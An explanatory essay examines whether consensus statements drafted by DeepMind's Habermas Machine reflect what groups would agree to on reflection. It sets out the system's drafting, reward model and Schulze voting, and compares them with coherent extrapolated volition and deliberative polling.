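# Machine-drafted consensus statements: do they show what a group would agree to on reflection?

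## What the statements are and what reflective agreement means

A machine-drafted consensus statement is a text that a language model writes on behalf of a group, using what each member has written about a question. The members then judge the statement. The best-studied system for writing them is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults living in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The experiments used several thousand questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

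In a round, each member first spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph that gives a position and usually some reasons for it. A language model, the drafting model, turns these paragraphs into several candidate group statements. Members rate and rank the candidates, then privately write critiques (objections or comments) of the winner. The model uses the critiques to revise the statement, and members rate and rank the new versions. Finally, each member says whether the winning revision is better than the winning first draft. The round takes about fifteen minutes, and the members never speak to one another. Mediators call this arrangement caucus mediation, in which the mediator deals with each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept.

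Suppose three people in a group of five want to lower the voting age to 16, because people of that age can work and pay tax. The other two think most 16-year-olds know too little about politics. The model writes a first draft in favour of the change, the two object, and the model revises the draft to support the change only if schools teach politics properly first. Four members now agree with the statement and the fifth somewhat agrees. This looks like common ground, but the model added the condition without any member asking for it.

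The ratings in such a round measure endorsement, meaning how far a member agrees with a group statement when asked. Tessler and colleagues asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", with seven possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and asked separately about the quality of the argument. Reflective agreement, by contrast, is what a group's members would agree to if they were better informed and had weighed one another's reasons. No questionnaire can measure it directly, because the members answering are not in that situation. Collective extrapolation is the attempt to infer it from what the members now think.

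What a group endorses can differ from what it would agree to on reflection. The five might endorse the condition about schools today and drop it next month, after learning that it would delay the change by a decade. They might also reject a text that they would accept after a few evenings of argument. Some groups may have no reflective agreement on a question at all, since well-informed people who have heard each other out can still disagree about when someone is old enough to vote.

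### Extrapolated volition and considered judgement

The most ambitious version of collective extrapolation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes what a superintelligent machine ought to do. Yudkowsky began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposed that the machine start by working out the volition of humankind.

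Four of his conditions describe the people whose wishes count: ourselves, if we knew more, thought faster (which he stretched to include thinking better), were more the people we wished we were, and had "grown up farther together". To explain the third, he supposed that Fred hates a man named Steve and wants to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred's volition then leaves out the murder. He included the fourth because people form their views in company, so a forecast of what someone would conclude alone in a padded cell would describe the wrong person.

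He also wanted the machine to act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge and cohere rather than interfere with each other. Coherence depends on the strength and clarity of a preference as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60%. Blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. If people's volitions prove too chaotic to predict, the machine should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He wanted people's own wishes to govern how the machine extrapolates and interprets them.

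Yudkowsky left a note in the essay saying that it had gone out of date within two days, and that he now doubted whether the rules about how much agreement an action needs belonged in the starting procedure. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that he edited, keeps the central idea that the machine should do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knows, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

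Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would first need long education and argument, and at long distance, you would find your own volition incomprehensible. A vote among a group's present members can therefore confirm an extrapolation only at short distance. Members would see anything more distant as a mistake, whether or not it was one. Yudkowsky thought that people acting for a friend should stay within short distance, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's decision.

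The defects of opinion polls led political scientists to a similar question. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, James Fishkin asks what the public would think should be done if it could consider an issue under good conditions, meaning accurate evidence for and against each option, extended discussion, and a chance to have questions answered. The views people hold afterwards are their considered judgements. To obtain them he devised the deliberative poll, which Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes. The organisers poll a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the original questions again in questionnaires. These are confidential because Fishkin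 thinks that a group that has to reach a verdict, as a jury does, pressures its members to go along with the crowd.

In *Deliberative Polling*, Robert Luskin asks what people would think if they knew more about the policy choices, had thought more about them, and had talked more with people from other walks of life. These are roughly the first, second and fourth of Yudkowsky's conditions, limited to what can be done in a weekend. The third condition is that people are who they wish they were, and deliberative polls have no counterpart to it.

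The deeper difference is in how the answer is found. Yudkowsky's machine starts from knowledge of people's minds, perhaps a complete readout of their brains, and infers what they would want, so nobody has to go through the education or the conversations. Fishkin's method relies on observation, because actual people get the information, discuss it and report what they think. It still requires an inference from the sample to everyone else. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the considered judgement of "the public" is counterfactual, since most of the public never deliberated. The inference holds only if the sample closely matches the population in attitudes as well as demographics. Fishkin regards even a citizens' jury of 25 as too small to represent the public. By that standard, a text that five people endorse represents at most those five people.

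Considered judgement also does not require agreement. In a deliberative poll in London in January 2010, a sample of the UK public considered the voting-age question. Stanford University reports that support for lowering the age to 16 was 40% before the weekend and 51% after it, so the group's considered judgement was almost evenly split. Yudkowsky's machine would have little coherence to act on. Reflective agreement combines the information and discussion that Fishkin insists on with Yudkowsky's demand that the resulting views converge.

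### From opinion polls to drafted text

Machine drafting is the latest in a series of methods for finding out what a public or a group thinks. The first was the opinion poll. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) quote the American pollster George Gallup, who claimed in 1939 that newspapers, radio and the sample survey had together created a town meeting on a national scale. But most of the public had not followed the debate. One person's opinion or vote hardly ever changes an outcome, so people have little reason to study the issues, and a poll records whatever comes to mind. It also limits them to a fixed list of answers.

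Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to address the lack of information and thought behind ordinary poll answers. *Considered Opinions*, a study of the method in Britain, says that an ordinary poll shows what the public "actually thinks" and a deliberative one shows what it "would think". Organisers have since run more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, by Stanford University's count. But participants choose among options that somebody else wrote, and the method takes a lot of time and is hard to extend to very large groups.

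Online platforms such as Polis address the problem of fixed options by letting participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software uses the votes to group people who vote alike and to find statements supported by people who otherwise have little in common. This works well for large numbers of people, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it handles reasoning badly, because participants react to separate sentences and the arguments that connect them play little part. Someone who would lower the voting age only if schools taught more politics has to find a statement that combines both points, or write one and wait for votes.

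A language model can read whole paragraphs, including the reasons people give, and write a new one that nobody in the group submitted. Revel and Pénigaud observe that systems of this kind still use a table of votes to choose among candidate texts, but a model fills in the table by predicting how each member would rate each candidate. In the Habermas Machine, the members then cast real votes on the few texts selected this way.

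Drafted text allows open-ended answers and is faster, but it gives up much of what made deliberative polls deliberative, so this series is not one of steady progress towards reflection. When Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK, they left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Participants could learn only from the drafts, which included whatever the model had kept of other members' reasons. Reading and criticising a draft still requires more than answering a poll. Revel and Pénigaud, looking across polls, platforms and model-written syntheses, conclude that few of these methods invite people to reflect on their position more than minimally.

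Machine drafting also has nothing like Yudkowsky's rule against guessing. The procedure ranks the candidate statements and always returns the top one, whether the group is nearly unanimous or evenly split. That statement may describe a disagreement instead of covering it up.

### Three views of an endorsed statement

Suppose the five members have endorsed the statement that supports votes at 16 on condition that schools teach politics first. On one view, the statement approximates their reflective agreement, so they would have ended up with roughly that condition if they had had more information and discussed their reasons for longer. On a second view, the statement records what the members find least objectionable now, and the condition survived because nobody minded it enough to object. On a third view, the group has no single collective will that the statement could match, and the statement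 is one of several reasonable representations of the group that different procedures could have produced.

The choice between these views matters in practice because some people want to use such texts as a source of values for AI systems. Alignment researcher Jan Leike subtitled his 2023 post *A proposal for importing society's values* "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Revel and Pénigaud describe proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the results, on the assumption that those results are legitimate. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), by contrast, argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions and using them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens seek information and hold governments to account.

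Suppose a developer trains a model to treat the statement on the voting age as the group's values. If the statement approximates reflective agreement, the developer has some reason to stand by it when a member later complains, because it represents what the members would say after more thought. Even then, Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. If the statement is only the text the members found least objectionable that afternoon, the developer can rely on it only until they learn something new, and should then ask them again. If the group never had a single will to find, asking again won't settle the matter either. A different drafting model or voting rule might have given the same five people another text that they would have endorsed just as warmly, so whoever picked the procedure helped decide what "the group's values"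 turned out to be.

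## How the Habermas Machine drafts, selects and revises a statement

In normal use, the Habermas Machine selects a group statement through two elections. The software runs the first before the members see any drafts, using ballots that a model has predicted for them. The members then vote on the few drafts that remain. Because the predicted ballots eliminate nearly all the drafts, what an endorsed statement can show depends heavily on how the model makes its predictions.

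### A round as the members see it

Tessler and colleagues gave each group three questions in about an hour. Before the first question and after the last, members rated how much they agreed with a one-line position on each question, such as "taxes are too high". The members knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements.

In the voting-age example, each of the five people writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average in the experiments was 65. The machine returns four initial statements, which the group rates and ranks. They then critique the statement that wins on the combined rankings.

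The machine writes the revised statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the initial winner. After members choose between the initial and revised winners, they answer a few questions about whether their views have changed.

Only the rankings affect which statement wins. A ranking shows which statement a member agrees with most, but not which ones the member disagrees with. Someone who dislikes all four statements still has to rank one first, and only the separate agreement ratings show that dislike.

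### Sixteen drafts and eighty scores

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that DeepMind published in 2022. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of this task. It writes sixteen independent drafts of an initial statement from the question and the members' opinions. The drafts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.

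In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say they used no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all sixteen drafts happen to favour lowering the voting age to 16, the election can only choose among versions of that position.

The reward model then scores the drafts. It is a smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters and an extra layer that outputs a single number. From the question, one member's opinion and one draft, it estimates how much that member would agree with the draft. With five members and sixteen drafts, it produces eighty scores. Sorting each member's sixteen scores from highest to lowest gives that member's predicted ranking of the drafts.

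To train the reward model, Tessler and colleagues used rankings that real members had given. A ranking of four statements contains six pairwise preferences, such as "this member prefers the first statement to the third". The researchers fitted these with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability:

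$$P_i(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{e^{r_i(a)} + e^{r_i(b)}}$$

Here $r_i(a)$ is the score of statement $a$ for member $i$, and the left-hand side is the probability that member $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the preferences members expressed. Tessler and colleagues also trained it, as a side task, to classify statements by whether members had rated their quality high or low.

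The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same member, so adding ten points to every score for one member wouldn't change any prediction about that member's preferences. A score of 3 for one member and 2 for another therefore doesn't show that the first member agrees more strongly, and adding up scores across the group would be hard to justify.

Tessler and colleagues give a related reason for turning the scores into rankings. A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine combined members' scores directly, which assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's. Combining scores this way may also reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. With rankings, the ballot of a member who detests one draft counts the same as the ballot of a member who mildly prefers another.

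Members have equal weight only if the reward model's predictions are equally good for everyone. When the model misinterprets a member's opinion, that member's vote in effect goes to the wrong draft. Tessler and colleagues warn that this may happen more often to people from underrepresented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who write most naturally in non-standard English. Members can't easily notice the error because they never see the losing drafts. The researchers suggest showing members the predictions and letting them correct mistakes, or asking a member for clarification when the model is uncertain.

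The winner of the simulated election becomes one of the statements that the group sees. To produce four statements, the software repeats the whole procedure four times, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe. The members therefore vote on four texts out of 64. (Sixteen drafts per election is the number in the original experiments, and the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues mentions 32 as an example.)

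Revision works the same way with more input. The drafting model also receives the critiques and the initial winning statement, and the reward model receives each member's critique along with their original opinion. To test whether the critiques mattered, Tessler and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. After writing critiques, members ranked statements from a version of the machine that had received the critiques and from a version that hadn't. They ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, so the improvement didn't come merely from a second attempt at drafting.

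### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that Markus Schulze set out in a 2011 paper. It begins by comparing the candidates in pairs. Suppose the voting-age group has three statements to choose from:

- A lowers the voting age to 16.
- B improves civic education and reviews the voting age later.
- C keeps the voting age at 18.

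Three members rank the candidates in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2. Under the Schulze method, a candidate that beats every other candidate head-to-head always wins, so the group's initial statement is A.

Two of the five members rank A last and nobody ranks B last, but the Schulze method gives no weight to that. Chooi and colleagues call the method "inherently majoritarian" because it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. In the Habermas Machine, the two members who lost can still write critiques of A, which may lead the drafting model to add a concession, such as the condition that schools teach politics first. But the revised drafts go through the same kind of election, in which the other three can again outvote them.

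Sometimes no candidate statement beats all the others. In a group of nine, for example, four members might rank the statements A, B, C, two might rank them B, C, A, and three might rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 7 to 2 and B beats C by 6 to 3, but C beats A by 5 to 4. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent.

The Schulze method resolves the circle by also counting indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, so a chain of wins runs from A to C. The strength of a chain is the number of votes behind its weakest win, which is 6 here. For each pair of candidates, the method finds the strongest chain in each direction and compares their strengths.

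| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 7 | B beats C, C beats A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 6 | C beats A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 6 | C beats A, A beats B: 5 | B |

A is ahead of both rivals and wins, although five of the nine members prefer C to A. That majority is the narrowest of the three, and the rule in effect overrides it. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice, would elect C from the same nine ballots.

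The example needs more than five people because a three-candidate cycle in a group of five always produces a tie for the weakest win. Each member's ranking can agree with at most two of the three wins, so the wins receive at most ten votes between them. Each win needs at least three votes, so at least two of the wins must be 3 to 2. There is then no single weakest win, and the procedure needs a further tie-break.

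### Drafts that say nearly the same thing

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that satisfies independence of clones, meaning that adding copies of a candidate can neither help nor hurt the position the copies share. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks together, with no other candidate between them. This property matters because the drafting model writes all sixteen drafts from the same input, so many are likely to be close variants.

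Suppose the drafting model produces three versions of A, and each of the three members who want votes at 16 prefers a different version. If each member had a single vote, the three versions would get one vote each and C would win with two. Under the Schulze method, each version of A still beats C by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials, the researchers also chose the Schulze method because it is robust to strategic voting.

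Independence of clones also has a drawback. Chooi and colleagues imagine that the drafting model writes 99 neutral statements, which the members regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, and the 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one would. An idea that the model produces once in a hundred attempts can therefore win as easily as one it produces every time, as long as it appears in the sample.

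Chooi and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers only exact clones, and they cite an election in which near-clone candidates changed the result under the Schulze method. Two drafts on the voting age that differ only in one clause about schools are not clones if even one member ranks C between them. The property helps protect against vote-splitting, but the number of similar drafts can still affect the result.

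### The training data and what each component contributes

Tessler and colleagues collected their data between January and August 2023. The training data covered 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. (Their 2026 paper gives the number of people as 2,110.) The researchers wrote 175 questions themselves, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more in the same style, and kept about 5,500 after vetting. They sorted the questions into 105 clusters and held twelve topics back from training to test the machine on unfamiliar subjects.

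The explainer *Habermas Machine* describes three rounds of fine-tuning the drafting model on its own higher-rated statements, each with new participants. In each round, the model wrote statements, participants rated how well they were argued, regardless of their own opinion, and the researchers kept those with an average rating above 5 out of 7. They then trained the model on roughly 5,000 examples, including top statements from earlier rounds. The researchers used participants' rankings, which reflected agreement, to train the reward model.

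To find out which parts of the system mattered, Tessler and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components and measures what gets worse. It drew on 1,692 new participants in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds. The explainer lists four versions of the machine:

- the full system, with the fine-tuned drafting model and the simulated election
- the fine-tuned drafting model without the election
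- the original Chinchilla with the election
- the original Chinchilla without the election

Members could rank statements from different versions of the machine without knowing how each had been produced. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. Selecting from sixteen drafts by predicted agreement raised endorsement more than training the drafting model to write better ones.

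This result supports the reward model and the voting rule as a pair. The versions without the election lack both, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the Schulze method. Almost any sensible way of combining the predicted rankings might have done as well in most groups, particularly where nearly everyone liked the same draft.

In one session described in the explainer, the versions diverged from the average result. Five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. In the initial phase, the full system's statement won. It mainly opposed compulsory voting and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. After the critiques, the winning statement came from the version without the election and differed from the initial winner only in minor details. The turnout proposal, like the imagined condition about schools,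 was a compromise that the members accepted but that came from the drafting model, since the reward model could favour such a compromise but not introduce one.

In the ablation, the component that raised endorsement most was a model trained to predict which texts people will agree with. High endorsement therefore shows that the selection worked as intended on the participants. It does not show whether the winning text matched the views they were moving toward or only the opinions they had typed a few minutes earlier.

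### Newer models

Language models have improved much since Chinchilla, so the 2024 results probably understate how well a current model could draft a group statement. It is less clear whether a current model would also predict members' rankings better. Tessler and colleagues found that their 1.4-billion-parameter reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024 that they prompted without special training.

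According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, the researchers tried two ways of getting rankings from Gemini. They asked it to rank the candidates for a given person, and they also ranked the candidates by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording given that person's opinion. Both methods beat chance but did significantly worse than the small reward model. The explainer calls the method based on wording strange and its failure unsurprising. The direct request is the more telling comparison, and there the small model had the advantage of training on thousands of real rankings from the same kind of participant. Tessler and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a larger model on such data would improve the results further.

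Tessler and colleagues have published the questions and the human feedback, so other researchers can try this. They note that a team could also build a Habermas Machine entirely from prompted chatbots. But the Gemini comparison is a reason to doubt that the predicted ballots would be as accurate.

Later systems have mostly changed the design. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the Habermas Machine addresses fairness only in the vote on finished drafts, while how the language model writes them stays opaque. Their alternative builds fairness into the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). In their tests, the resulting statements suited the worst-served participant better than the Habermas Machine's did. But their method uses a language model to represent each participant's viewpoint, so the result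 doesn't show that real members would notice the difference.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes further in replacing the members. The team includes Michiel Bakker, a lead researcher on the Habermas Machine. On their public platform, each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and joins deliberations while they are away. The agents write and rank the candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents move it. Instead of writing critiques, users can edit anything their agent has submitted.

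Low and colleagues found signs that the underlying language models strongly shaped the agents' contributions. The average similarity between opinions in a deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes alone, against 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. The platform has only 159 agents, the comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and similar opinions may sometimes reflect similar users. Still, if a general-purpose model fills gaps in its information about a person with its own default answer, its predicted ballots would shift in the same direction for everyone.

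The agents on this platform also have to produce an opinion before they can rank anything, whereas the Habermas Machine starts from a paragraph that the member wrote minutes before. Neither Blair and Larson nor Low and colleagues repeated the original experiments with groups of real people and a newer drafting model, so the evidence on how members respond to such statements still comes largely from 2022 models and 2023 data.

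### What the training rewards

Tessler and colleagues state that they trained the Habermas Machine only to produce group statements that maximised endorsement. In practice, they trained the drafting model on statements whose arguments participants had rated highly, and the reward model on participants' rankings of statements by agreement. Participants gave these ratings and rankings in the same session, shortly after reading the statements.

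Members reflect somewhat before ranking the revised statements, because they first read several drafts and write a critique. But the reward model is trained to predict how they rank the statements at that moment. The training doesn't measure whether they would give the same ranking a month later, after hearing experts, or after arguing with one another. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if the members' opinions rest on a false belief, the statement may too.

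A reward model that predicted today's rankings perfectly would therefore favour the condition about schools, even if the five would drop it once they learned how long it would delay the change. To train a model to favour what people would accept on reflection, researchers would have to let them see the evidence and discuss it before collecting their rankings.

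## The view that the text approximates reflective agreement

A group might move towards reflective agreement during a session with the Habermas Machine, even though the system is not trained to produce it. If reading the drafts and writing critiques improves members' views, the statement they endorse may be a better guide to what they would think after a long, well-informed discussion than anything they wrote at the start.

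### The argument

Set out step by step, the case is:

1. People get closer to their reflective agreement when they weigh one another's reasons free of social pressure.
2. Drafting and critique supply part of this, because each member reads a text that combines the group's reasons and responds to it in private.
3. The members' views then move towards a shared position.
4. So the final statement lies nearer to the group's reflective agreement than the members' opening opinions did.

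Social pressure can keep people in a room from saying what they think. Tessler and colleagues note that some discussants exaggerate their views to gain influence, and that loyalty to a group can entrench beliefs. In caucus mediation, members don't speak in front of one another. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues add that the machine will not judge anyone for a view and need not reveal who holds it. A member who supports lowering the voting age to 16 but thinks her own son is too young to vote can write that down without embarrassment.

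Critique is the part of the round that most resembles weighing reasons, since members have to say what is wrong with a text that draws on other people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found that members in each of three cohorts preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two times in three. The experiment that withheld critiques from the machine suggests that the critiques were partly responsible for this preference.

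The conclusion needs care, because one version of it is true of almost any compromise. Suppose positions lie on a scale from 0 (keep the voting age at 18) to 10 (lower it now). Member $i$ starts at $x_i$, and the group's reflective agreement would be at $r$. If the statement's position $t$ is a weighted average of the opening positions, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, then

$$|t - r| \le \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - r|$$

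wherever $r$ happens to be. With opening positions of 9, 8, 8, 2 and 1, an equally weighted compromise sits at 5.6. If reflective agreement is at 7, the compromise is 1.4 away from it and the members are on average 3 away. If it is at 3, the distances are 2.6 and 3.8.

Anyone could use an opinion poll to calculate a compromise between the members' opening opinions, without the members reflecting. The final statement has to be closer than that compromise to what the group would agree to on reflection. The case for this view therefore depends on what happens to members' views during the session, and why.

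### Who makes the claim

Tessler and colleagues claim less than this. They wrote in 2024 that the process "genuinely aided the emergence of shared perspectives", a claim about the views people held when the session ended. In 2026, they defined common ground as propositions that participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. Someone can accept a proposition in that sense and still reject it on reflection. Tessler and colleagues also describe the machine's statements as proposals that should prompt further discussion.

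The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public talk by Tessler and Bakker, records a challenge to even the weaker claim. José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people reach agreement through argument or only collects and refines the common ground they already had. Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative".

Leike is the clearest advocate of the stronger claim. On his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he presented his proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. He was concerned with the value questions that AI systems already face, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion, and with harder ones to come, such as which drugs are safe to approve. He said that people could build his proposal in the medium term and that it would greatly improve on the current situation. His post appeared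 nineteen months before the Habermas Machine paper, so it sets a goal for such systems and can't be an interpretation of that paper's results.

Other writers propose similar ideas. Rountree and Gastil's *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* recommends running hypothetical deliberations with a language model, "either with or on behalf of human participants". A deliberation simulated on someone's behalf is in effect a forecast of what that person would conclude, and so a form of collective extrapolation. But Rountree and Gastil want the simulations to support human judgement rather than replace it, and one use they propose is training facilitators. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* treats mediation by systems like the Habermas Machine as an early step, then discusses AI representatives that deliberate for people.

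The four-step argument combines Leike's goal with experiments by Tessler and colleagues. Whether it succeeds depends on those experiments, which they designed to support a more modest conclusion.

### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured movement by comparing members' ratings of the one-line positions before and after each session. They calculated group agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of the group from the larger side's. If 80% of a group agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, group agreement is 60. The measure ranges from 0 for an even split to 100 for unanimity.

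Group agreement rose in all three main cohorts, by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In the first cohort, the share of groups that were unanimous on a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

These average changes are small. When one member of a five-person group moves from the minority to the majority, group agreement rises by 40 points. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one member switching in every fifth group and nobody else moving. The GovLab reports that Tessler himself called the shifts small but significant. A defender of the view can reply that fifteen minutes on each question could hardly produce larger shifts, and that the argument only needs movement in the right direction.

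Some of the rise might come from asking people the same question twice. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, one in 2022 on the metaverse and one in 2023 on generative AI. Each poll had a control group that answered the survey twice and did nothing else. Opinions in the control groups still usually drew closer together, with variance increasing on only 2 of 71 questions in the first poll and 1 of 44 in the second. People whose first answer was extreme, sometimes by chance, tend to answer more moderately the next time.

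For comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who went through a similar session but rated one another's opinions and never saw a group statement. Agreement within these groups fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. Neither repeating the question nor reading other people's opinions is therefore enough to explain the rise in the mediated groups.

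The same result also poses a problem for the view it supports. People in the opinion-exposure groups read each other's reasons in the original words, without a mediator's text to steer them towards agreement. According to the argument, this is close to what reflection requires, yet they did not converge. They may have reflected and stayed divided, in which case something other than reflection produced the convergence in the mediated groups.

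Defenders can answer that several separate paragraphs are hard to weigh against one another, and that a statement combining them does some of the weighing for the reader. As some evidence for this, Tessler and colleagues found that the more a member endorsed the final statement, the more that member's later position depended on the others' starting positions. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who has already come to share the group's view has more reason to endorse a statement of it.

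The opinion-exposure groups also skipped the critique phase, so the comparison changed two things at once, and writing a critique may be what moves people. The experiment with human mediators provides evidence against this. One participant in each group wrote a statement that competed with the machine's, and there was again no critique phase. An exploratory analysis by Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human's statement won. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did.

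That protects the conclusion that mediation causes convergence, but it weakens the link to reflection. If groups converge just as well without writing critiques, the step that most resembles weighing reasons may contribute little.

The measure of group agreement also covers only a one-line position, such as "we should lower the voting age to 16", and not the full statement. Five people who all come to accept that position may still disagree about whether schools should teach politics first, a condition that the statement adds.

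### The virtual citizens' assembly

If people change their views because of the reasons they hear, separate groups that discuss the same question should tend to move in the same direction, because many of the same reasons will come up in each. Tessler and colleagues, who trace this idea to Habermas, tested it in their virtual citizens' assembly.

The 200 participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. They followed the usual procedure in small groups, which all discussed the same nine questions on topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important. Group agreement rose significantly, as in the other cohorts, and the researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five of the questions.

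| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |

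Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

The asylum and national pride results are the most useful to defenders of this view. Each position began with support from fewer than half of the participants, so a pull towards what most people already thought would not easily explain why support grew. The two shifts also do not follow one party's line, since the left usually favours easier asylum and the right more often promotes national pride.

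But members of a group can move in the same direction without agreeing. After the session on asylum, about half of the assembly supported easier entry. The assembly might eventually have agreed if further reflection had continued the trend, but the change over one hour doesn't show where the trend would have stopped.

The analysis was also exploratory, not one of the main tests the researchers had committed to in advance. Testing nine questions makes it more likely that at least one shift will appear by chance. The shifts on prisons and asylum remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this, but the other three may not. Every group in the assembly also used the machine, so a common shift might come from something the drafts shared rather than from the members' reasons. Tessler and colleagues did look for an effect of slanted drafts, however, and did not find one.

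The lack of movement on Brexit has two plausible explanations. By 2023 most people in the UK had heard the arguments many times, so their views may already have been close to what they would hold on reflection. If so, the lack of change is consistent with the reflective view. Alternatively, the machine may only move opinions that people hold loosely, and the GovLab records Tessler's comment that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected. The shifts on other questions may then reflect how weakly people held their opinions more than the quality of the reasons they read.

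### Reasons or conformity

Tessler and colleagues found that about 77% of rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Ratings also moved towards the majority's position on average. Tessler and colleagues relate this to "parallel belief updating", in which people who start from different positions move in the same direction.

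They take the growth of some minorities as a sign that the statements did more than favour the majority, but minorities would sometimes grow by chance. In a group split four to one, four people can leave the majority and only one can join it, so if members changed sides at random, the minority would grow more often than the majority. In fact majorities grew more often, so the pull towards the majority was stronger than a comparison of the two percentages suggests.

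Conformity would produce that kind of pull, but the arguments themselves might too. The side with more members usually contributes more arguments, and sometimes it has more members because its arguments are better.

Defenders have several replies to the charge of conformity. Members never meet, and they write and vote in private. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, participants surveyed after the sessions almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. A stronger reply comes from the opinion-exposure groups, whose members could count how many people were on each side. If knowing the majority's view were enough to make people adopt it, these groups should have converged too, but they did not.

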